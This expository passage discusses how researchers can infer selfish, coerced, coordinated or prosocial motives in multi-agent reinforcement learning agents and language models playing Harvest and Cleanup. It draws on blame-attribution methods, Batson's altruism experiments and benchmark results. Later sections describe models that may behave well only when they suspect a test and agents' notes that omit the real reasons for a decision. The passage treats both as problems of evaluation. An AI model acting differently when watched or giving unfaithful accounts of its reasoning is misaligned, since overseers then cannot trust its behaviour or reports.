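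In the original Harvest experiment, the agents that fired also ate. To separate the effects of firing and eating, we could compare each agent with a copy that eats the same way but can't use its beam. This would show how much its shots helped or harmed the group, but not whether it fired to protect the orchard or to remove a competitor. Heuillet and colleagues didn't examine time-outs or report peace, reasoning that agents quickly learn not to use the beam. In the original experiment, that was true only of the early phase.

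### Blame for falling short

If a group does badly, we may want to know who is responsible for the shortfall. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare a group with the best it could have done. The shortfall is

Δ = J(best joint policy) − J(actual joint policy)

where J is the group's expected discounted return. For any subset S, Δ_S is the improvement its members could have made by choosing the best policies available to them while everyone else carried on as before. The baseline is thus the best possible replacement, not an absent or idle agent.

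Suppose that three agents all harvest and nobody cleans, so the total is zero. If the river needs one cleaner, the best total is 100, with one agent cleaning and two harvesting. If it needs two cleaners, suppose the best total is 60. The blame for each agent is then:

| Cleaners needed | Shortfall | Improvement one agent could make alone | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
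| One | 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 25 | 33.3 |
| Two | 60 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 11.4 |

The simplest method assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made alone. When one cleaner is enough, the blame adds up to 300 units for a shortfall of 100. When the river needs two cleaners, the method assigns no blame, because no agent could have improved the total alone. The Banzhaf index assigns too much blame in the second case, 90 units for a shortfall of 60. Triantafyllou and colleagues found both problems in an experiment where four agents had to coordinate their routes through a graph.

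Shapley values always add up to the shortfall, but another weakness is that an agent can get more blame for switching to a policy that improves the group's result. This is because the calculation also includes how well the policy would work if other agents had changed theirs, and a policy that works well with bad partners may work badly with good ones. In a test with two agents steering one vehicle, the second agent could override the first. The second agent acted best when it had an accurate model of its partner, but it didn't get the least blame then.

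Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this while also distributing the whole shortfall, treating equal agents equally and assigning no blame to agents that make no difference. Their own method, average participation, takes the improvement each subset of agents could have made, divides it equally among the members that make a difference, and averages over all the subsets. It satisfies a weaker form of the condition that better performance shouldn't bring more blame. However, it can leave some of the shortfall unassigned, as in the second row of the table, where the three agents share only 34 of the 60.

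All the methods that use subsets need a lot of computation here. To calculate credit, we only have to run existing policies, but to calculate blame, we have to find the best policies for every subset. For ten agents, that could mean 1,023 separate training runs, and in a game as complex as Harvest we couldn't be sure that any of them had found the best policy.

We may also have to estimate the agents' policies from recordings of their behavior. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that treating an estimated policy as the true one often leads to blaming an agent too much. They suggest considering every policy consistent with the evidence and assigning the agent the lowest blame it would receive under any of them, which leaves more blame unassigned when we know less about the policies.

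### Single events and intentions

Shapley values average over many episodes, and Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that these averages can't explain a particular episode or action. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) deals with specific events, such as the loss of an orchard in one game. To study such an event, we need a causal model that can replay the episode with the same random draws while changing only some of the agents' choices.

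Even then, changing one action and checking whether the event still happens can miss a cause. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, but Suzy still broke it. The definition of causation it uses counts her throw as a cause because it lets us hold fixed that Billy didn't throw. Agent 0 in the Cleanup program described above is in Suzy's position, with agent 2 ready to take over. Deciding what to hold fixed is difficult because three agents make 3,000 choices in 1,000 steps, so we couldn't try every combination.

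Causing an outcome isn't the same as being to blame for it. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, blame depends on how likely the outcome seemed before the agent acted and on what the alternative would have cost. Let δ be the amount by which action a makes a bad outcome more likely than action a′ would, or zero if it doesn't. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × [K − max(cost of a′ − cost of a, 0)] / K

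K is a number larger than any action's cost, and the larger K is, the less the cost reduces blame. An agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest of its values across the alternative actions. Suppose a river will clog with probability 0.9 if B harvests and 0.2 if B cleans, and cleaning has a cost of 30 apples for B. Then δ is 0.7, and B's blameworthiness is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if K = 100, or 0.7 × 0.25, about 0.18, if K = 40.

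When Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this to overfishing, they run into the same problem as leave-one-out differences. If each fisherman has good reason to expect the others to overfish, his own restraint would hardly change the outcome, so he bears little blame. Yet the fishermen as a group could easily have saved the stock, so their collective blameworthiness is close to 1. The paper leaves open how to divide this blame among them.

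For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with a default, often doing nothing. They give more praise when the agent sacrifices more by acting, but none if it didn't intend the good outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been certain anyway. Suppose B and C were going to get their 100 apples whatever A did. A would then have no reason to clean if its only aim was to let them eat, but it would still have a reason if its aim was to avoid a fine.

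This is much closer to a test of motive than anything based on the group's total, but it has two difficulties. First, an agent can intend an outcome as a means to something else. If B and C give A a share of what they harvest, a selfish A intends them to harvest so that it gets its share. Second, the definition requires the agent's utility function, which we would already need to know to identify its motive.

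### The same credit for different motives

Shapley values can be computed from the totals alone, so they are much easier to obtain, but they are the same for any reasons for cleaning that produce the same totals. A may clean because it gives weight to what B and C eat. It may have learned to clean under threat, in a game with a penalty beam, like the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Or it may clean because its program assigns the job to agent 0. If A and B then swapped numbers, B would get the 53.3 and A the 23.3, with no change to the program.

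Individual runs can give evidence about motives that is lost in the average. If A cleaned only when B was there to punish it, A and C would collect nothing without B, and the Shapley values would be 43.3 for A, 43.3 for B and 13.3 for C. But an agent that learned to clean under threat may keep cleaning after the threat is gone, as would an agent that cares about the others or one that simply follows its program. If A cleans in every run, its Shapley value is 53.3 whichever of these three kinds of agent it is.

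## Tests that change incentives or partners

An agent that cleans the river in every episode may care about the others, fear the beam or follow a rota. We can't tell which by watching it clean more often, so we need a situation in which these motives lead to different actions. If we disable the beam and make sure the agent knows, an agent that cleaned out of fear has no reason to continue, while one that cleaned for the others' sake still does. Psychologists have long used the same method to test whether people ever help others unselfishly.

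### Helping or walking away

People who feel empathy for someone in distress are more likely to help. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson argued that they help for the other person's sake, but they could instead be helping for a selfish reason, to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer. Both motives lead people to help if they would otherwise have to keep watching. But if they can leave, they can end their own discomfort without helping.

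Batson and colleagues tested this in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), where 44 female students watched another student receive electric shocks and could then offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes one of the experiments in detail. The victim, "Elaine", was acting in a scripted recording. To vary empathy, the researchers gave participants a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very similar to their own or very different. They told some participants that they could go if they declined to help, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. The two explanations predict:

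| | Free to leave | Must keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, on either explanation | Less help | More help |
| High empathy, if helpers want relief | Less help | More help |
| High empathy, if helpers want Elaine to suffer less | Much help | Much help |

Participants with high empathy volunteered even when they could easily leave, which matched the altruistic prediction. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, psychologists have run more than half a dozen experiments with this logic.

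In one variant, Batson and colleagues told participants that the shocks would be clearly painful, and even those with high empathy tended to leave if they could. They may still have cared about the victim. If helping makes a person worse off by c and the victim better off by b, a person who gives the victim's welfare a weight w helps only if w × b > c. The prospect of painful shocks may have raised c above w × b.

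Critics also suggested that leaving might not bring relief, because people with high empathy might expect to keep thinking about Elaine. They would then have a selfish reason to help even when they were free to leave. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to forget the victim. Participants who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget easily. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) list other selfish explanations that Batson's group had tested, including the wish to avoid disapproval, guilt and shame. Each needed its own experiment, because a design that rules out one selfish motive may not rule out another.

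Cialdini and colleagues argued that people help because they feel at one with the victim, in which case helping may not be altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that feeling close to someone is different from believing that you are the same person. The distinction also matters in self-play, because even if two copies of a policy are identical, when each is rewarded only for the apples it eats, a copy that leaves an apple for the other gives up reward.

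### Predictions for trained agents

Several changes to Harvest or Cleanup can help distinguish between motives for helping. The table below assumes that an agent has a single motive, understands the change, and could still benefit others by helping. "Selfish" includes agents that help to earn favours or a good reputation.

| Change | Selfish | Coerced | Coordinated | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
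| Disable the beam | Continues if helping still pays | Stops | Continues if its partners do | Continues |
| Announce the agent's last round | Stops once it can't benefit itself | Stops if the penalty would come too late | Continues if the plan covers that round | Continues |
| Hide identities | Stops if it was building a reputation | Stops if punishers can't tell who did what | May fail if roles depend on identity | Continues |
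| Replace the partners | Depends on what they reward | Stops if they don't punish | Fails until a new plan forms | Continues |
| Offer a costly gift with no return | Gives nothing | Gives nothing | Gives only if the plan requires it | Gives if the benefit is large enough |

Disabling the beam is the best test for coercion, but selfish, coordinated and prosocial agents can all pass it. The best single test for a prosocial motive is whether an agent will give a gift that lowers its own reward. Even if it does, we would have to check that it isn't giving because someone trained it to press that button.

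In the final steps of a Harvest episode, sparing an apple benefits nobody, so even a considerate agent should eat it. In a last-round test, the agent under test should therefore leave while the others play on. Suppose it must leave with 500 steps to go, and one apple is left in the patch that regrows about 0.06 apples per step as long as one remains. Its partners can be relied on to spare that apple. If the agent eats it, the agent gains 1 apple and the others lose about 30, so it should spare the apple unless it is selfish enough to value theirs at less than about 1/30 of its own.

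To rule out habit, we can also make the conduct useless. If the river starts to clean itself, a prosocial agent should stop cleaning, because its work no longer helps anyone. A coerced agent might carry on if the others still punish idleness, and an agent with a fixed routine would carry on regardless.

Researchers must also decide whether to let the agents keep learning during a test. If they freeze the policies, an agent may keep avoiding a beam that no longer works. If they let learning continue, the training reward starts to reshape the policy, as it did for the copied innovators in Eccles and colleagues' study. Testing agents immediately after the change, and again after further learning, would separate what they had already learned from what their reward now encourages.

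### Giving and taking apples

Hughes and colleagues came closest to the costly-gift test with the button games mentioned earlier, in which two agents are in separate rooms. Each of the three games ends when the agents have collected all the apples:

| Game | Starting apples | What the button does |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All on the left | Moves the apples the left agent hasn't eaten to the right |
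| Give | Twice as many on the left | Lets the left agent add apples on the right at no cost to its own supply |
| Take | Twice as many on the left | Lets the right agent remove the left agent's uneaten apples |

In the Dictate and Give games, the neighbour can't harm or repay the agent with the apples. Guilty agents pressed the button in Give as well as in Dictate, while selfish agents didn't use the buttons in any of the three games.

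These games test different preferences. An agent that shares in Dictate, for example, may dislike being ahead rather than value what the other eats. Suppose the left agent starts with 20 apples, eats k and sends the rest. If it gives the other agent's apples a weight w, the outcome is worth k + w(20 − k) to it. This rises with k whenever w is below 1, so an agent that values another's apple at half its own would keep everything. Now suppose the agent gives the other's apples no direct weight but loses β for each apple by which it is ahead. Once it has eaten at least half, the outcome is worth k − β(2k − 20), which falls with k if β is above 1/2, so it should stop at 10 apples.

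In Give, the agent loses at most the time it takes to press the button, so almost any concern for the other agent is enough to make it press. An intermediate sacrifice would be more informative. If the agent had to give up 1 apple to provide the other with 3, pressing would show that w was above 1/3, provided that the agent had no other reason to press.

The agents presumably learned these games with guilt or envy still in their training reward, since neither Harvest nor Cleanup has such buttons. Their choices therefore show that the reward formula produces the expected behaviour in a simple setting, but not that agents trained in Cleanup had learned a concern they would carry over to a new game. To test that, researchers would have to teach agents what the button does without rewarding them for pressing it, then see which ones press it.

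Psychologists use similar choices to measure social value orientation, the weight a person gives to others' outcomes, but only one person decides how to divide the money. Suppose you can have $100 while a stranger gets $10, or you can each have $85. The second option costs you $15 and gives the stranger $75 more, so it is worth taking if you value the stranger's dollar at more than a fifth of your own. You might also take it because you like equal shares. Another choice, between $85 each and $80 for you with $150 for the stranger, would help separate these reasons, since only someone who wants the stranger to have more is likely to give up $5 and end up with less than the stranger.

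Formal measures combine many such choices. The triple-dominance measure has nine items, each with one option that is best for the chooser, one with the largest total and one that puts the chooser furthest ahead. It assigns a person to a type if at least six of their answers fit that type. The slider measure has six main items, each with nine possible divisions, and nine more items to distinguish people who want a large total from people who want equality.

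In Harvest, an agent may strip a patch because it doesn't care about the others or because it expects them to strip it first. A choice between two fixed divisions of a reward rules out the second reason, because nobody else makes a decision. Researchers could easily put such choices to a language model in words, although its answers might not match what it would do in Harvest.

### Unfamiliar partners

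*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most systematic way of replacing partners. Researchers train a "focal" population in a game, then put some of its members in the same game with a "background" population they have never met, and allow no further learning. In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, they are in the minority, which tests whether they adapt to the strangers' conventions. A third mode fills the whole game with copies of one agent to show what happens when everyone behaves as it does.

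The first version of Melting Pot had over 80 of these test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* has over 250. The tests are difficult for groups that succeed through a fixed division of labour. Suppose that training the seven agents described earlier, whose apples grow only if three of them clean, has produced three permanent cleaners and four permanent harvesters. In the benchmark runs of *Melting Pot 2.0*, the researchers drew focal players at random from the trained agents and could pick the same agent more than once. If they filled all seven places that way, about 36% of teams would have fewer than three cleaners and eat nothing. Those teams would fail even though the agents' motives had not changed, because the agents' success depended on having the right mix of teammates.

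The main score in Melting Pot is the average return of the focal agents, which measures how well they do for themselves among strangers. It can miss prosocial conduct altogether. Suppose one focal agent joins six background agents that never clean. The focal agent earns nothing whether it cleans all the time or waits in the field with them, but the others earn 50 each if it cleans and nothing if it waits. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the background agents' average return as a secondary measure, along with how evenly any benefit or harm falls on those agents.

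Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward were often less robust with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own reward. The group-reward agents may only have learned to rely on teammates that behaved in a particular way, so the result doesn't show that they cared less about others. Replacing partners is a good test of whether a group's success depends on familiar partners. It tests motive only if the newcomers can still benefit and the agent can see how to help them.

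### Eight language models and a change of company

*OpenSocialJax* (October 2026) changes the agents' partners and uses agents that can adapt during the test. Guo and colleagues put language models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In Cleanup, agents must pick up two tools in the right order to make a cleaner, and only 7 of the 16 ordered pairs do anything. In Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it gives and how fast it regrows. Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of rules.

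A team of five agents plays five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules. Each agent sees only the area around it, can't talk to the others and never learns their scores. It keeps notes during a trial and rewrites them at the end as a short list for the next trial. Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in teams of its own copies, with three sets of hidden rules per game. They then tested mixed teams with one agent from each of five models, under the same rules and instructions.

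In the same-model teams, most models learned useful tool recipes in the first two trials of Cleanup, but the work then tended to fall to fewer agents. After the second trial, one copy of GPT-6-Luna wrote that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. Its teammate wrote that it had cleared 49 tiles, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and eaten nothing. The two were the same model with the same instructions, though from their conduct we might call the first selfish and the second selfless. The cleaner also noted that it still didn't know how clean the river had to be before apples would grow, so it may have been working towards a harvest that it never reached.

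Skill with the tools also affected how much the teams cleaned. From the second trial on, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 ate their first apple after 47 steps on average, while teams of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B took 257. Qwen3.5-4B made about 21 pick-ups for each working tool, and Claude made about 2. A team that can't make the tools will clean very little, even if its members are all eager to help.

In Harvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Claude's teams kept their orchards alive the longest and earned the most, which might suggest that they showed the most restraint. But dividing each model's average return by its points per apple gives a rough count of the apples each agent ate:

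| Model | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples eaten (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 13.6 |

Claude's agents earned about 52% more than GPT-6-Luna's. They ate about 19% more apples, and each apple was worth about 27% more because they usually picked it at its most valuable stage. More than half of Claude's lead therefore came from the higher value per apple. Its orchards also lasted longer, but that may partly be a side effect of waiting for apples to reach the right stage, because apples left hanging help their neighbours regrow.

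Some of the restraint was deliberate. After seeing a patch stripped, one Claude agent wrote "Never take the last 3 of a patch." But from the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back didn't help because the others, which were copies of the same model, would take the apples anyway. The orchards failed sooner once the copies expected this of each other, although the model and its instructions had stayed the same.

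### Which motives still fit

In the mixed teams, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning in Cleanup, and its share of the cleaning grew over the trials, but its return was much lower than in its own teams. The mixed team collected more apples than any same-model team except Claude's, and the models that cleaned least gained the most from joining a mixed team. In Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow. Its return fell to the level of the other models, and the orchard ran out as early as it did for their same-model teams.

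Based on the scores of all-Claude teams, we would have expected Claude to cooperate in both games. In mixed teams, it kept cleaning but no longer showed restraint. This helps predict how the model will behave, but several motives could explain both results.

Coercion probably doesn't explain the cleaning in Cleanup, because the instructions describe no way for agents to attack or fine each other. Self-interest might, since even a lone cleaner can be better off than it would be beside a filthy river. Claude's agent wrote that its own best role was clearing a particular kind of waste and that agent D never cleaned, which would make sense for an agent dividing up a job. A prosocial agent might have cleaned for the same number of steps.

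To find out whether cleaning left Claude's agent better off, researchers could rerun the mixed team and prevent that agent from cleaning. The river might become too dirty for apples to grow, or another agent might clean it instead. In one of GPT-6-Sol's own teams, an agent that had decided to leave cleaning to the others set off for the river when it saw no apples left in the orchard.

The Harvest result is also weaker evidence against a prosocial reading than it may seem. If a rival will eat any apple that Claude leaves, leaving it is worth only w to Claude, where w is the weight Claude gives to others' apples, while eating it is worth 1. An agent that counts others' apples at half its own should therefore eat. Claude's note about held-back apples, quoted earlier, fits an agent with moderate concern for the others as well as one with none. In another note, Claude called leaving apples to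 regrow "futile", which would be a reason to stop leaving them for any agent that wanted the orchard to last.

Guo and colleagues told the agents how many trials there would be, so the agents knew which trial in each episode was the last. In the same-model teams, agents may have cleaned less in later trials because they had learned that others would do it, or because little time remained for others to clean in return. Running some teams without announcing the number of trials would help separate these explanations.

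Every result is harder to interpret because the agents were told that only their own score counts. A model that shares readily without this instruction may compete hard when following it. Before treating Claude's conduct as a trait of the model, we would want to see how it behaves when the instructions don't mention a score.

### The agents' notes as evidence

The notes include reasons that a record of moves can't show, such as an expectation that others will strip a patch. What an agent writes can also influence what it does, because it sees its notes again at every step and the reply format puts the reason for a move before the move itself.

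There are two reasons not to take the notes at face value. After its second trial in Cleanup, an agent run by GLM-5.3-Flash planned to make a tool quickly and clear a stretch of the river, but in the third trial it cleared nothing. It may have changed its mind or failed to make the tool, but either way its plan did not match what it did. Guo and colleagues also asked for notes on how to play, which gave the agents little occasion to write about whether they cared for anyone, so the absence of kind words is weak evidence of selfishness.

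In research on other tasks, language models have often used hints planted in questions and then explained their answers without mentioning the hints. A note can likewise sound sincere and make sense, yet omit what led to the decision.

An agent's notes are most useful as predictions. GPT-6-Sol's agent noted a plan to check the river if apples stopped appearing, and it went there when it saw an empty orchard. This plan is much better evidence of a selfish interest in cleaning than the agent's remark about letting the others clean while it harvested, because the plan correctly predicted what the agent would do when conditions changed.

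Researchers could go further by changing Claude's note that agent D never cleans to say that D always cleans, then restarting the trial from the same point. If Claude then cleaned less, its belief about D was probably one of its reasons for cleaning. If Claude cleaned as much as before, it might have relied on what it had seen for itself, or the note might not have affected its choice. Researchers would need to run each version several times, since a language model can choose differently even when its notes are the same.

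### Agents that recognise a test

A capable agent may behave well because it realises that someone is testing it. Batson's experiments face a similar problem. His group took great care to convince some participants that nobody would know whether they had helped. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no such precaution works on a participant who believes that an all-knowing God punishes the unkind. That person could help for selfish reasons in every condition of the experiment.

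A language model that suspects it is being evaluated is in the same position, because the researcher can always observe it. Hiding the agents' identities from each other wouldn't remove its reason to make a good impression. Suppose the initial probability is 0.2 that an agent is prosocial, 0.1 that it behaves well only when it suspects a test, and 0.7 that it is selfish. The first two kinds pass a test with probability 0.9, and the third with probability 0.1. After one pass, the probability that the agent is prosocial rises to about 0.53, and after two, to about 0.65. Repeating the test can never raise it above 2/3, because prosocial and test-aware agents pass equally often.

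Repeating the same test therefore doesn't help, and researchers need to vary how much the situation looks like a test. They could let the beam fail without warning in the middle of a long, ordinary episode and compare the result with an announced trial. If the agent is considerate only in the announced trial, a likely explanation is that it suspected a test. If it behaves the same way in both, the worry is smaller but remains, since the agent may suspect a test all the time.

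Small networks trained only on Harvest are unlikely to recognize that they are being tested, but unfamiliar conditions can still make a test misleading. An agent that has always played with eleven others may act strangely in an almost empty orchard. If it strips the patches there, the cause may be confusion rather than selfishness. Giving agents some practice in the altered setting, without rewarding the behavior being tested, would reduce this problem.

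### Can any set of tests settle the matter?

Even with all these precautions, a finite set of tests never proves a motive, because several reward functions can fit the same choices. Some possible motives are also neither selfish nor prosocial. An agent that just wants a clean river would keep cleaning without a beam, among strangers and in its last round. We could distinguish it from a prosocial agent only by removing everyone who could eat the apples.

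Batson's own standard was to rule out every known selfish explanation and accept what remained until someone proposed a new selfish explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his case as strong but unfinished, because nobody has systematically tested the rival explanation that people help because they believe in divine punishment. We should expect claims about artificial agents to be provisional in the same way.

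Tests can still narrow the possible motives enough to be useful. If an agent gives up 1 apple to provide another agent with 3, but refuses to give up 1 to provide 1, it behaves as if an apple for the other agent were worth between a third of an apple and a whole apple for itself. That range excludes pure selfishness in this setting and lets us predict the agent's choice at many other exchange rates. Some decisions don't require knowing the motive. Someone who wants to know whether a group would look after its orchard without a beam can switch off the beam and watch for long enough that the agents have time to notice.
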